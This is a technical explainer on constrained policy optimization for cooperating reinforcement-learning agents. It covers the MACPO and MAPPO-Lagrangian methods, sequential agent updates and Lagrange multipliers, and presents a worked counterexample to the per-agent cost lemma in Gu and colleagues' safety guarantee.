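# Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization for Cooperating Agents: MAPPO-Lagrangian, MACPO and Related Methods

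## Cooperating agents with limits on cost

Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how several learning agents can do a task together while keeping some measure of harm under a set limit. In one example, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant has to run along a corridor 10 metres wide, and different agents control different legs. In one version, four agents control two joints each. The simulator gives a cost of 1 whenever the robot's torso comes within 1.8 metres of a wall or the robot topples over. All four agents receive the same reward for running. No agent can steer the ant alone, and when it drifts towards a wall, it is often unclear which leg caused the drift.

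*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced this task to test two training methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Both try to solve the same problem, a constrained Markov game.

### The constrained Markov game

A constrained Markov game models several agents that act in a shared environment and try to maximize reward while keeping costs under limits. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$ (for the ant, roughly the positions and velocities of its parts). Each agent $i$ picks an action $a^i_t$, and these form the joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$. The agents share one reward $R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$, each agent incurs its own costs, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on $s_t$ and $\mathbf{a}_t$.

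An agent's policy $\pi^i$ gives the probability of each of its actions. The joint policy $\pi$ is a product policy, which means that each agent draws its action independently:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi^i(a^i \mid s).$$

The aim is to make the expected total reward as large as possible,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big],$$

while every cost $j$ of every agent $i$ stays at or below its cost limit $c^i_j$:

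$$J^i_j(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C^i_j(s_t, a^i_t)\Big] \le c^i_j.$$

A joint policy that meets all of these inequalities is feasible. If any agent exceeds any of its limits, the joint policy is infeasible.

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. Gu and colleagues set it to 0.99 and run the ant for 1,000 steps, so contact with the wall at step 500 counts only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, times as much as the same contact at the start. A limit on discounted cost therefore mostly restricts costs in the near future, and its value is not directly comparable with a plain count of the costs in an episode.

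The usual reason for keeping cost separate from reward, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that an agent penalized 100 per collision may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. To set the penalty, the designer has to guess an exchange rate between speed and collisions, and a bad guess produces a robot that is reckless or does not move. With a constraint, the designer specifies how much cost is tolerable, and training determines the exchange rate.

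### Per-agent costs and shared costs

A per-agent cost applies to one agent and has its own limit, while a shared cost applies to the whole team and has a single limit. Suppose two agents have expected costs of 3 and 9. The second agent violates a per-agent limit of 6, but the team's total of 12 satisfies a shared limit of 12. A shared cost lets one agent use allowance that another leaves unused, which is sensible for something like total energy use but less so if each cost measures damage to a particular robot.

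Gu and colleagues use per-agent costs. Each cost $C^i_j(s_t, a^i_t)$ depends only on the state and the agent's own action, so other agents can raise that agent's total cost only by influencing later states. Gu and colleagues defend this restriction as realistic with the example of a car that runs a red light. The car may put no other car at immediate risk of hitting a pedestrian, but the traffic it causes can create hazards soon afterwards.

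The restriction makes the mathematics much easier, because an agent can estimate how a change in its own policy will affect its own cost without knowing the other agents' new policies. But it fits some ordinary dangers badly. Two cars can each be safe entering an unprotected junction alone but crash if they enter together, and Gu and colleagues use this case to explain why safety needs coordination. Under their formula, the cost can only reflect the crash one step later, when the cars have already collided in the current state. This delay may hardly matter if the time steps are short. Their ant example does not quite fit the formula either, because its cost at time $t$ depends on the torso's position at time $t+1$, which all the legs together determine.

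Later work often drops the restriction. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a separate cost and limit for each agent but lets every cost depend on the joint action, and defines the team's safety cost as the sum of these costs. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) and *Co2PO* (2026) each use a shared cost with one limit. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines shared and individual limits. Its two four-legged robots have a shared cost and a shared limit, and an allocation step then gives each robot a portion of that limit.

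### Learning a policy from data

In practice each policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and training adjusts $\theta$ by trial and error. Policy gradient methods run the current policy, look for actions that turned out better than usual, and make those more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the most common estimate of the direction in which to move the parameters as

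$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big].$$

The quantity $\hat A_t$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. A critic, which is a second network, estimates that average by predicting the total future reward $V(s)$ from a state. Suppose the critic predicts 20 now, the next step pays a reward of 1, and the critic predicts 21 for the state that follows. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the result is better than predicted by $1 + 0.99 \times 21 - 20 = 1.79$. Most implementations combine these differences over several steps, with declining weights, into one advantage estimate.

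A cost critic predicts future cost, just as a reward critic predicts future reward. The cost advantage measures how much more cost an action brings than the policy's average in that state, so a positive value is undesirable.

Collecting data is slow, so taking many training steps on one batch saves time. The policy being trained then differs from the old policy that gathered the batch. The standard correction is to weight each sample by a ratio $w_t$, the action's new probability divided by its old one. The average of $w_t\hat A_t$ is called the surrogate, and it estimates from old data how a new policy would change the reward. The estimate is reliable only while the new policy stays close to the old one, because a very different policy would visit states that the batch hardly covers. Schulman and colleagues tried maximizing the surrogate on seven simulated robot tasks without limiting how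 far the policy could move. The resulting policies averaged −0.39 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

A trust region limits how far one update may move the policy. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, which for two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ is $\sum_a p(a)\log\big(p(a)/q(a)\big)$. It is zero when the two are identical. If an agent chose between two actions at 50/50 and now chooses at 60/40, the divergence from the old policy to the new one is about 0.02. A trust-region method maximizes the surrogate while keeping the average divergence over states below a small $\delta$.

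For costs the trust region is also a safety device. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that a single agent which keeps a surrogate of its cost under the limit $d$, and stays inside the trust region, ends up with a true expected cost of at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\, m}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $m$ is the new policy's largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, in any state. The result is reassuring in form and very loose in size. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the second term comes to about 1,400 times $m$, so the bound certifies very little unless $m$ is tiny.

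Enforcing a trust region takes a fairly elaborate calculation at each step. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method of Schulman and colleagues, replaces it with clipping. Each sample still contributes its advantage times a weight, but the weight now has a cap or a floor:

$$\begin{cases}\hat A_t \cdot \min(w_t,\ 1+\epsilon) & \text{if the advantage is positive,}\\ \hat A_t \cdot \max(w_t,\ 1-\epsilon) & \text{if it is negative,}\end{cases}$$

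typically with $\epsilon = 0.2$. PPO maximizes the average of these contributions. Take an action with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.5. The objective rises as the new probability climbs to 0.6, where the ratio reaches 1.2, and is flat from there on, so this sample gives no reason to go further. If instead an action with a negative advantage has become more likely, the second line keeps the full unclipped penalty and the gradient still pulls the policy back. On the seven robot tasks clipping scored 0.82, ahead of every version that penalized KL divergence (0.74 at best).

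However, clipping is weaker than a trust region. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that clipping limits the incentive to change the policy but does not bound the probability ratio or the KL divergence, so it does not guarantee safety. Updates from other samples in the batch can still push a ratio well outside the clipping range. Because MAPPO-Lagrangian relies on clipping, a bound like the one above does not apply to it.

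During training in a simulator, the algorithm has access to the full state, but on a real robot, a leg's controller may have only its own sensors. Methods therefore usually use centralized training with decentralized execution. The critics receive the full state, while each agent's policy network, its actor, receives only that agent's own observation $o^i$. Gu and colleagues train one global reward critic, a cost critic for each agent's cost, and one actor per agent. After training, only the actors are used. No component checks the cost limit while the robot runs, so any behavior that limits cost must already be encoded in the actors' parameters.

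The product policy defined earlier lets every agent see the full state $s$, so the theory differs slightly from the software. *SafeDiSTL* instead writes the product with local observations, which is closer to what the trained networks do.

### The Lagrangian and the multiplier update

None of this yet shows how to trade reward against cost. Take a general problem: maximize $f(x)$ subject to $g(x) \le 0$. The Lagrangian method folds the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, a non-negative penalty weight $\lambda$:

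$$\max_x \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ f(x) - \lambda g(x).$$

If $x$ breaks the constraint, $g(x)$ is positive, and the inner minimization can push the value down without end by raising $\lambda$. If $x$ respects the constraint, $-\lambda g(x)$ is zero or positive, so the smallest value comes at $\lambda = 0$ and equals $f(x)$. The outer maximization therefore ignores every $x$ that breaks the constraint and picks the best of the rest, which is the original problem again. For a team with a single cost $J_C$ and limit $c$ it becomes

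$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_C(\pi) - c\big).$$

No algorithm can carry this out literally, with a penalty that leaps between zero and infinity. A primal-dual method alternates instead. It improves the policy for a while with $\lambda$ fixed, then moves $\lambda$ a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the objective:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - c)\big).$$

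Cost above the limit raises the multiplier and cost below the limit lowers it. (Maximizing over policies for a given $\lambda$ reverses the order of the max and the min, and the two orders can give different values, a discrepancy known as the duality gap.)

Suppose the limit is 10, the team's measured cost is 14, the multiplier $\lambda$ is 0.3 and its step size $\alpha$ is 0.05. The new multiplier is $0.3 + 0.05 \times 4 = 0.5$. Suppose also that an action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 5. The policy update uses the combined advantage, which is the reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times the cost advantage. With the old multiplier this is $2 - 0.3 \times 5 = 0.5$, so training makes the action more likely. With the new one it is $2 - 0.5 \times 5 = -0.5$, so training makes the action less likely. If the team's cost then falls to 8, the multiplier drops to 0.4 and the combined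 advantage is zero.

The rule is well known for adjusting the multiplier too late. As long as it stays above zero, the multiplier equals its starting value plus $\alpha$ times the sum of all past excesses, so it keeps climbing while cost is above the limit and is still high when cost falls below. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* describes the rule as integral control, which reacts to accumulated error, and attributes to it the oscillation and overshoot that make agents violate their constraints during training. A multiplier that starts at zero also rises only after the team has exceeded the limit, so training does not penalize cost until then.

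### What an expected-cost limit does not promise

The constraint applies to the average cost over episodes, so individual episodes can exceed the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which satisfies a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. The multiplier does not correct for this, because its update depends only on the gap between the mean cost and the limit, not on how costs are spread across episodes.

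This can happen with optimal policies too. In a toy problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can go left any number of times before it goes right, and each move left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage. With a limit of 5 on expected damage, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its damage averages 5, but about 13% of episodes exceed 10. Going left exactly five times earns the same expected reward and never does more than 5 damage, but both policies satisfy the expected-damage constraint equally well.

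Tetteh and Fleming also measured trained agents on single-agent navigation tasks with a limit of 25 on undiscounted episode cost. On the task where they compared five standard algorithms, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of between 110 and 229, depending on the algorithm. Four of the algorithms exceeded the limit even on average, with mean costs of 47 to 55, so their bad tails are partly due to failing to meet the constraint. Constrained Policy Optimization met the limit with a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes still averaged 139. Tightening the constraints on that task drove the reward towards zero and left the tail above about 130. On the two running tasks with the worst tails, however, training against a lower limit brought the tail within bounds with little loss of reward.

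*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists a stricter constraint, which requires the total cost to stay under the limit with at least a chosen probability. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers the case where that probability is 1. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian use neither and limit the average cost instead. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that calculating an exact expected cost would take infinitely many episodes, so every reported figure is an estimate from a finite sample.

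### Where the methods come from

Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard treatment of the constrained Markov decision process, the single-agent version of the problem. Linear programming finds the best policy when the states are few and the environment's probabilities are known, but it cannot handle robots with continuous joints and unknown dynamics. For these, Achiam and colleagues proposed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which maximizes the reward surrogate inside a trust region while keeping the cost surrogate under its limit. Two years later, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued that constrained learning should be the standard formalism for safe exploration. Their baselines included PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier on cost to PPO.

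MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian also build on methods for teams without constraints. MAPPO (2021) applies PPO to cooperating agents with a joint critic. HATRPO and its clipped variant HAPPO, also from 2021, update the agents one after another, and each update accounts for those already made. MACPO combines these sequential updates with CPO's constrained step. Despite its name, MAPPO-Lagrangian updates its agents in sequence, as HAPPO does, and adds a multiplier for each agent's cost.

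## Updating agents one after another, and the safety guarantee

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian update one agent at a time, because changes that would each raise the team's reward on their own can lower it when agents make them together. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and share this reward:

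| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 plays 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 2 | −1 |

Suppose each agent currently plays 0 with probability 0.7, which gives an average reward of 0.75. If agent 2 keeps its policy, agent 1 can expect $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 1 = 1.1$ from playing 1 and only $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ from playing 0, so it should switch to 1. The game is symmetric, so agent 2 should switch too. If both switch at once, they get −1, the worst reward available. If agent 1 switches first and agent 2 then recalculates, agent 2 can expect 2 from playing 0 and −1 from playing 1, so it plays 0 and the team gets 2.

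Small simultaneous steps do no harm in this game. If both agents raise their probability of playing 1 from 0.3 to 0.4, the average reward rises to 0.80. If both go past 0.5, the average reward falls below its starting value. How small the steps must be depends on how strongly the agents' actions interact, which a trust region around each agent's own policy does not measure.

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where trust regions fail in this way. The reward is the product of two numbers, and each agent draws its number from a normal distribution with variance 1. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, and a KL limit of 0.5 lets each mean move by up to 1. Agent 1 gains by moving up and agent 2 gains by moving down. If they move together, the means end at 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls from −0.06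 to −0.56. If agent 1 moves to 0.75 first, agent 2 then gains by moving up to 1.25, and the expected reward rises to 0.94.

HATRPO and HAPPO, which the same paper introduced, both use this sequential order.

### Splitting the team's advantage

The sequential scheme rests on a simple identity. Number the agents in the order in which they update. Let $Q^{1:m}(s, a^1,\dots,a^m)$ be the expected total reward when agents 1 to $m$ take the given actions in state $s$ and the remaining agents follow their current policies. With $m=0$ this is the ordinary value $V(s)$, and with $m=n$ it is the value $Q(s,\mathbf a)$ of the full joint action. Agent $m$'s advantage, given what the agents before it do, is

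$$A^m(s, a^1,\dots,a^m) = Q^{1:m}(s,a^1,\dots,a^m) - Q^{1:m-1}(s,a^1,\dots,a^{m-1}).$$

Adding these up over all the agents gives

$$\sum_{m=1}^n A^m = (Q^{1:1} - V) + (Q^{1:2} - Q^{1:1}) + \dots + (Q - Q^{1:n-1}) = Q - V,$$

because every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The right-hand side is the team's joint advantage $A(s,\mathbf a)$. This is the whole proof of the advantage decomposition. It needs no assumption about how the team's value splits into individual values, unlike methods such as QMIX.

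In the game above, the joint action in which agent 1 plays 1 and agent 2 plays 0 has an advantage of $2 - 0.75 = 1.25$. Agent 1's share is $1.1 - 0.75 = 0.35$ and agent 2's is $2 - 1.1 = 0.9$. If both play 1, the shares are 0.35 and −2.1. Simultaneous updating goes wrong because agent 2 values its switch to 1 at 0.35, which is correct only if agent 1 keeps its current policy. If agent 1 also switches to 1, agent 2's switch is worth −2.1.

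The order of the agents changes each agent's share of the advantage but not the total. If agent 2 comes first, it has an advantage of −0.15 for playing 0, and agent 1 has an advantage of 1.4 for playing 1. So the decomposition is a valid way to coordinate updates but a poor way to assign credit or blame to each agent.

### Why the reward cannot fall

Kuba and colleagues combine the decomposition with a theorem from TRPO, the 2015 trust-region method that preceded PPO. The theorem bounds the error of the surrogate by a constant times the KL divergence between the old and new policies. For a product policy the KL divergence of the whole team in a given state is the sum of the agents' own divergences, since the logarithm of a product is a sum. Both the surrogate and the penalty therefore split by agent:

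$$J(\bar\pi) \ \ge\ J(\pi) + \sum_{m=1}^{n}\big[L^m - \nu D^m\big], \qquad \nu = \frac{4\gamma \max_{s,\mathbf a}|A(s,\mathbf a)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the old joint policy and $\bar\pi$ the new one. $L^m$ is the average of $A^m$ over the states the old policy visits, with agents 1 to $m$ following their new policies. $D^m$ is the largest KL divergence, over all states, between agent $m$'s old and new policies.

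Each agent in turn chooses the policy that maximizes its own bracketed term. Keeping the old policy makes this term zero, because a policy's average advantage over itself and its distance from itself are both zero. The maximum is therefore at least zero for every agent, so the team's reward cannot fall.

This holds for any update order, but Kuba and colleagues draw a new random order at every iteration. They prove that if every order keeps a fixed non-zero chance of being drawn, the policies can only settle at Nash equilibria, where no agent can raise the reward by changing its policy alone. A Nash equilibrium can still earn much less than the best joint policy. In the two-agent game, the agents are at an equilibrium when each plays 1 with probability 0.4, which earns an average reward of 0.80, while the best joint policy earns 2.

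On simulated robots with one agent per body part or group of parts, HATRPO and HAPPO earned more reward than MAPPO and two other baselines, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. This is only moderate evidence that sequential updating itself helps, because Kuba and colleagues ran MAPPO with one set of parameters shared by all agents, which is a handicap when agents need different policies. In their extreme example, $n$ agents are rewarded only when a particular half plays 0 and the other half plays 1, or the reverse. The best shared policy earns $2/2^n$ of the reward that separate policies can. On three maps of the video game StarCraft II, every method compared won all its games.

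### The factor M

Agent 2's calculation must use agent 1's new policy, but the batch of data came from the old one. Reweighting the old batch solves this, as in PPO for a single agent.

Let $\hat A(s,\mathbf a)$ be the estimated joint reward advantage for a sample. The first agent uses $M^1 = \hat A$. After agent $m$ has updated, the algorithm computes

$$M^{m+1}(s,\mathbf a) = \frac{\bar\pi^m(a^m\mid s)}{\pi^m(a^m\mid s)}\, M^m(s,\mathbf a)$$

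and hands it to the next agent as its advantage. Samples in which earlier agents took actions that they now favor count for more, and samples with actions they have moved away from count for less.

In the earlier game, suppose agent 1's update raises its probability of playing 1 from 0.3 to 0.6. Samples in which agent 1 played 1 then have a ratio of 2, and samples in which it played 0 have a ratio of about 0.57. Without the factor, agent 2's average advantage would be 0.35 for playing 1 and −0.15 for playing 0, so agent 2 would move towards the bad outcome. With the factor, the averages are −0.55 and 0.45, so agent 2 moves away from that outcome. Both averages are 0.15 higher than agent 2's true advantages because they include the gain from agent 1's update. This excess is the same for both of agent 2's actions, so it does not affect the gradient.

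The team needs only one joint reward critic, however many agents there are, which is a practical benefit. The drawback is that the updates can be noisy. In a team of six, the last agent's advantages are multiplied by five ratios. If each ratio is at the edge of the usual clipping range, their product can be anywhere from 0.33 to 2.5, and it can sometimes fall outside that range. The updates also have to run in order instead of in parallel, although Zhong and colleagues analyzed the extra computation and concluded that it need not be a concern.

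MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian apply $M$ only to reward advantages. Gu and colleagues leave the cost advantages unweighted because, in their theory, an agent's cost surrogate does not depend on the other agents' new policies, and this is the weak point of the safety guarantee.

### Algorithm 1 and its guarantee

Algorithm 1 of Gu and colleagues is the idealized procedure that MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian approximate. It depends on Lemma 4.3, which bounds how much cost $j$ of agent $i$ can rise when the whole team changes policy:

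$$J^i_j(\bar\pi) \ \le\ J^i_j(\pi) + L^i_j(\bar\pi^i) + \nu^i_j \sum_{h=1}^n D^h, \qquad \nu^i_j = \frac{4\gamma \max_{s,a^i}|A^i_j(s,a^i)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The cost surrogate $L^i_j(\bar\pi^i)$ is the cost advantage of agent $i$'s new policy, averaged over the states that the old joint policy visits. Other agents appear in the lemma only through $D^h$, the distance each agent's policy moves. If the lemma holds, an agent can control its own costs without knowing in which direction its teammates' policies have changed, provided the changes are small.

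At each iteration, the algorithm computes the exact reward and cost advantages for all states and actions, calculates the penalty constants, and puts the agents in a random order. Agent $h$ in that order then goes through three steps.

First it calculates a KL radius, which protects the other agents' limits:

$$\delta^h = \min_{l\neq h,\ j}\ \frac{c^l_j - J^l_j(\pi) - L^l_j - \nu^l_j\sum_{u<h} D^u}{\nu^l_j}.$$

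The numerator is how much room agent $l$ has left under its limit after the updates so far. $L^l_j$ is zero for an agent that has not yet updated. Dividing by $\nu^l_j$ converts this room into a distance that agent $h$ may move.

Next comes the safe set. It contains the policies of agent $h$ that lie within the radius and also keep its own costs under their limits:

$$J^h_j(\pi) + L^h_j(\pi^h) + \nu^h_j\sum_{l\le h} D^l \ \le\ c^h_j \quad\text{for every } j.$$

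The printed algorithm multiplies the earlier agents' distances by those agents' own constants. The lemma and the proof in the appendix both use agent $h$'s constant, as above, so this looks like a misprint. If the earlier agents' constants are smaller than agent $h$'s, implementing the printed version would make the safe set too large.

Finally, agent $h$ picks the policy in the safe set that maximizes its reward surrogate minus the KL penalty, as in HATRPO.

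Suppose two agents each have an expected cost of 9, a limit of 10 and a penalty constant of 39,600. Agent 1 updates first, moving a distance of 0.00001 and raising its own cost surrogate by 0.5. The movement also uses up $39{,}600 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.4$ of each agent's room below the limit. Agent 1 has about 0.1 left, so agent 2 may move at most 0.0000026, about a tenth of agent 1's initial radius. Agents that update later may be limited to smaller steps, which is another reason to randomize the order.

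Theorem 4.4 states that with this procedure the reward never falls and every joint policy during training satisfies every limit. This would be a strong result, since most safe-learning methods guarantee safety only at the end of training, if at all. The theorem requires exact advantages, exact maximization, KL divergences measured in the worst state, and a safe starting policy.

Gu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the starting policy must be safe. A comment in the algorithm allows unsafe initial policies and refers to the experiments, in which teams that started unsafe reduced their costs. But the appendix assumes a safe start. If an agent that updates later is already over a limit, the numerator in the first agent's radius is negative. KL divergence cannot be negative, so the first agent's safe set is empty. The experiments are evidence that the approximate methods can recover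 from an unsafe start, but the theorem does not cover that case.

### How far the theory is from practice

The steps that the theory allows are tiny. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, the penalty constant is

$$\nu = \frac{4 \times 0.99 \times 1}{0.01^2} = 39{,}600.$$

If a cost is 1 below its limit and the cost surrogate does not change, the agents' KL divergences may sum to at most $1/39{,}600$, or about 0.000025. A single agent that chose between two actions with equal probability could use all of this by moving to about 50.4% and 49.6%.

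In the Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo experiments, Gu and colleagues gave MACPO a KL threshold of 0.0065, which is about 260 times the theoretical limit and enough to move the same agent to about 55.7/44.3. The threshold applies to each agent separately, so four agents together may move about 1,000 times as far as the theory permits. It also limits the average divergence over the states in the batch, while the theory limits the divergence in the worst state.

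These assumptions make the allowance larger than it would be in the experiments. The ant's cost limit was 0.2, so its slack could never reach 1. With the same constant, a slack of 0.2 would reduce the allowance to 0.000005. The largest cost advantage is probably also above 1, because a single action that sends the ant towards a wall can incur a cost at several later steps.

TRPO has the same gap between its theorem and its implementation. It is reasonable to treat the theorem as a reason to take small steps and then judge the method by its results, but any safety claim for the trained robots must then come from measurements. MACPO solves an approximate constrained step for each agent, which Gu and colleagues acknowledge can produce an infeasible policy, and MAPPO-Lagrangian uses only clipping and a penalty.

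### A counterexample to Lemma 4.3

More seriously, Lemma 4.3 is false as printed. The following counterexample is a new calculation rather than a published result, but it is short enough to check by hand.

Suppose two cars, agents 1 and 2, meet at a junction, similar to the red-light example that Gu and colleagues use to defend their cost model. In the starting state, agent 2 runs the light with probability $p$. If it does, agent 1 ends up in a traffic jam, where it incurs a cost of 1 whatever it does, and the episode ends. If agent 2 stops, the episode ends at no cost. Agent 1's actions have no effect in any state, and its cost depends only on the state and its own action, as the model requires.

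Agent 1's expected cost is $0.99p$, since the jam comes one step after the start. Now calculate its cost advantages. In the starting state every action of agent 1 has the same expected cost, $0.99p$, so every advantage is zero. In the jam every action costs 1, so every advantage is zero again. The surrogate $L^1$ is therefore zero, and so is the penalty constant $\nu^1$, because it is proportional to the largest advantage. The lemma reduces to

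$$J^1(\bar\pi) \le J^1(\pi).$$

If agent 2 goes from running the light 10% of the time to 90%, agent 1's expected cost rises from 0.099 to 0.891, even though this inequality implies that no change by either agent can raise agent 1's cost.

The lemma's bound can fail even when the advantages and penalty constant are not exactly zero. Suppose agent 1 has a choice in the jam between a cost of 1 and a cost of 1.000001. Its largest advantage is then at most one millionth, and the penalty constant is at most 0.04. For the same change by agent 2, whose KL divergence is about 1.76, the lemma's upper bound on the rise is at most 0.07, but the actual rise is at least 0.79.

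Theorem 4.4 has the same problem. Suppose the team gets a reward of 1 whenever agent 2 runs the light, agent 1's cost limit is 0.5, agent 2 has no cost of its own, and training starts at $p = 0.1$. The initial policy is safe, and every quantity is known exactly. Agent 1's penalty constant is zero, so its limit places no finite bound on agent 2's radius. The reward penalty keeps agent 2's steps small, but each step still raises $p$, and after enough iterations agent 1's cost exceeds 0.5, even though training started from a safe policy.

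The mistake is in the first step of the lemma's proof. Gu and colleagues apply the TRPO theorem to the old and new joint policies. This is valid, but the theorem then requires the cost advantage of the joint action, $A^i_j(s,\mathbf a)$. They instead use the single-agent advantage, $A^i_j(s,a^i)$, in both the surrogate and the constant. The single-agent advantage averages over the other agents' actions under their old policies, so it doesn't account for changes in those policies.

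With the joint-action advantage the example works out correctly. In the starting state, agent 1's cost advantage is $0.99(1-p)$ if agent 2 runs the light and $-0.99p$ if it stops. If agent 2's new probability is $p'$, the average is

$$p' \times 0.99(1-p) - (1-p')\times 0.99p = 0.99(p'-p),$$

which is exactly how much the cost rises.

The reward half of the theorem does not contain this mistake, because its proof uses the joint-action advantage throughout and splits it with the decomposition. The reward therefore still cannot fall as long as each agent's current policy is in its safe set.

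### Whether later work repairs the lemma

The journal version of the method is Gu, Grudzien Kuba and colleagues (2023), *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control*, in *Artificial Intelligence*. The abstract on its project page repeats the claim that the algorithm is guaranteed to satisfy safety constraints at every iteration, and it mentions no correction. An abstract would not normally mention a changed lemma, so this does not settle whether the proof was fixed. Later authors have generally accepted the result. For instance, *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) presents the two methods as theoretically proved.

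*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) extends the lemma to a cost shared by the whole team. Its penalty constant uses the joint-action advantage, so the constant is no longer zero in the junction example. However, the surrogate still accounts for only one agent's policy change, and the new bound fails in the same example.

If the cost in the jam is a team cost, the discount factor is 0.5 (chosen to keep the numbers readable), and agent 2 raises its probability of running the light from 0.50 to 0.55, the expected cost rises by 0.025. If the bound uses agent 1's surrogate, that surrogate is zero. The largest joint-action advantage is 0.25, which makes the constant 2, and the KL divergence is about 0.005. The bound then allows a rise of about 0.010, which is less than the 0.025 rise in expected cost.

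A larger constant would not help. When an agent changes its policy slightly, the effect on a teammate's cost is roughly proportional to the change, but the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change. Any fixed multiple of the KL divergence is therefore too small to cover the effect of a small enough change, and small changes are the ones the theory is supposed to make safe.

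There are at least two ways to get a valid bound. One is to treat costs as HATRPO treats reward, by summing all agents' cost surrogates, each of which accounts for earlier updates through the factor $M$. Each agent must then estimate how its actions affect every cost in the team, including costs assigned only to other agents. *SafeDiSTL* describes a later method, IsCPO, that takes a similar approach. Its agents update in random order under a global cost, and each passes on information so that the next can account for the effect on the shared constraint.

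The other way keeps each agent's surrogate separate and assumes the worst about everyone else. If $m$ is the largest joint-action cost advantage in absolute value, the other agents' changes can add at most

$$\frac{2m}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_{h\ne i}D^h}$$

to the surrogate. Adding this term to the right-hand side of Lemma 4.3, and using $m$ in the penalty constant as well, gives a correct inequality. (The term follows from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two distributions by the square root of their KL divergence.) With $m=1$, a discount factor of 0.99 and a slack of 1, the total KL that the other agents may use falls from 0.000025 to about 0.000013. With a slack of 0.01 it falls from 0.00000025 to about 0.000000005, a factor of about 50. So a team could in principle be safe at every iteration, but it would almost stop learning as it approached a limit.

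The junction example is also harsher than the tasks on which Gu and colleagues tested their methods. For the ant, every agent's cost depends on the position of the same torso. A leg that pushes the robot towards a wall therefore raises its own cost along with everyone else's, and its surrogate includes that effect. The missing term matters most when one agent can raise another's cost without raising its own, although agents with a common cost can still exceed the limit together if each uses the same remaining room below it.

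## MACPO: a constrained step for each agent

MACPO is the practical version of Algorithm 1. It keeps the random order of agents and the factor $M$, but each agent chooses its new policy by solving an approximate problem that it builds from one batch of data.

When its turn comes, an agent maximizes its reward surrogate while keeping each of its own cost surrogates under that cost's limit and the average KL divergence from its old policy no greater than a fixed $\delta$. Gu and colleagues thereby drop three protections from Algorithm 1: the KL penalty on the reward, the KL terms in the cost constraints, and the radius that stops one agent from using up its teammates' room under their cost limits. Under MACPO an agent checks only its own costs, starting from their values before any agent updated. If four legs all incur the same torso cost and it is 0.06 below the limit, each leg's constraint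 allows a planned rise of 0.06, so the planned rises can total 0.24.

### The linear-quadratic problem

Let $x$ be a small change in the agent's parameters. The reward surrogate changes by about $g^\top x$, where the gradient $g$ lists how fast the surrogate rises with each parameter. The cost surrogate changes by about $b^\top x$, where $b$ is its gradient. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at the old policy, so the divergence is approximated by its second-order term, $\tfrac12 x^\top H x$. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of the divergence's second derivatives, which measures how strongly the agent's action probabilities respond to a change in each direction.

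Write $e = J(\pi) - c$ for the excess of the agent's cost over its limit, so that $e$ is negative when there is room. With one cost, the agent's problem is

$$\max_x\ g^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad e + b^\top x \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12 x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

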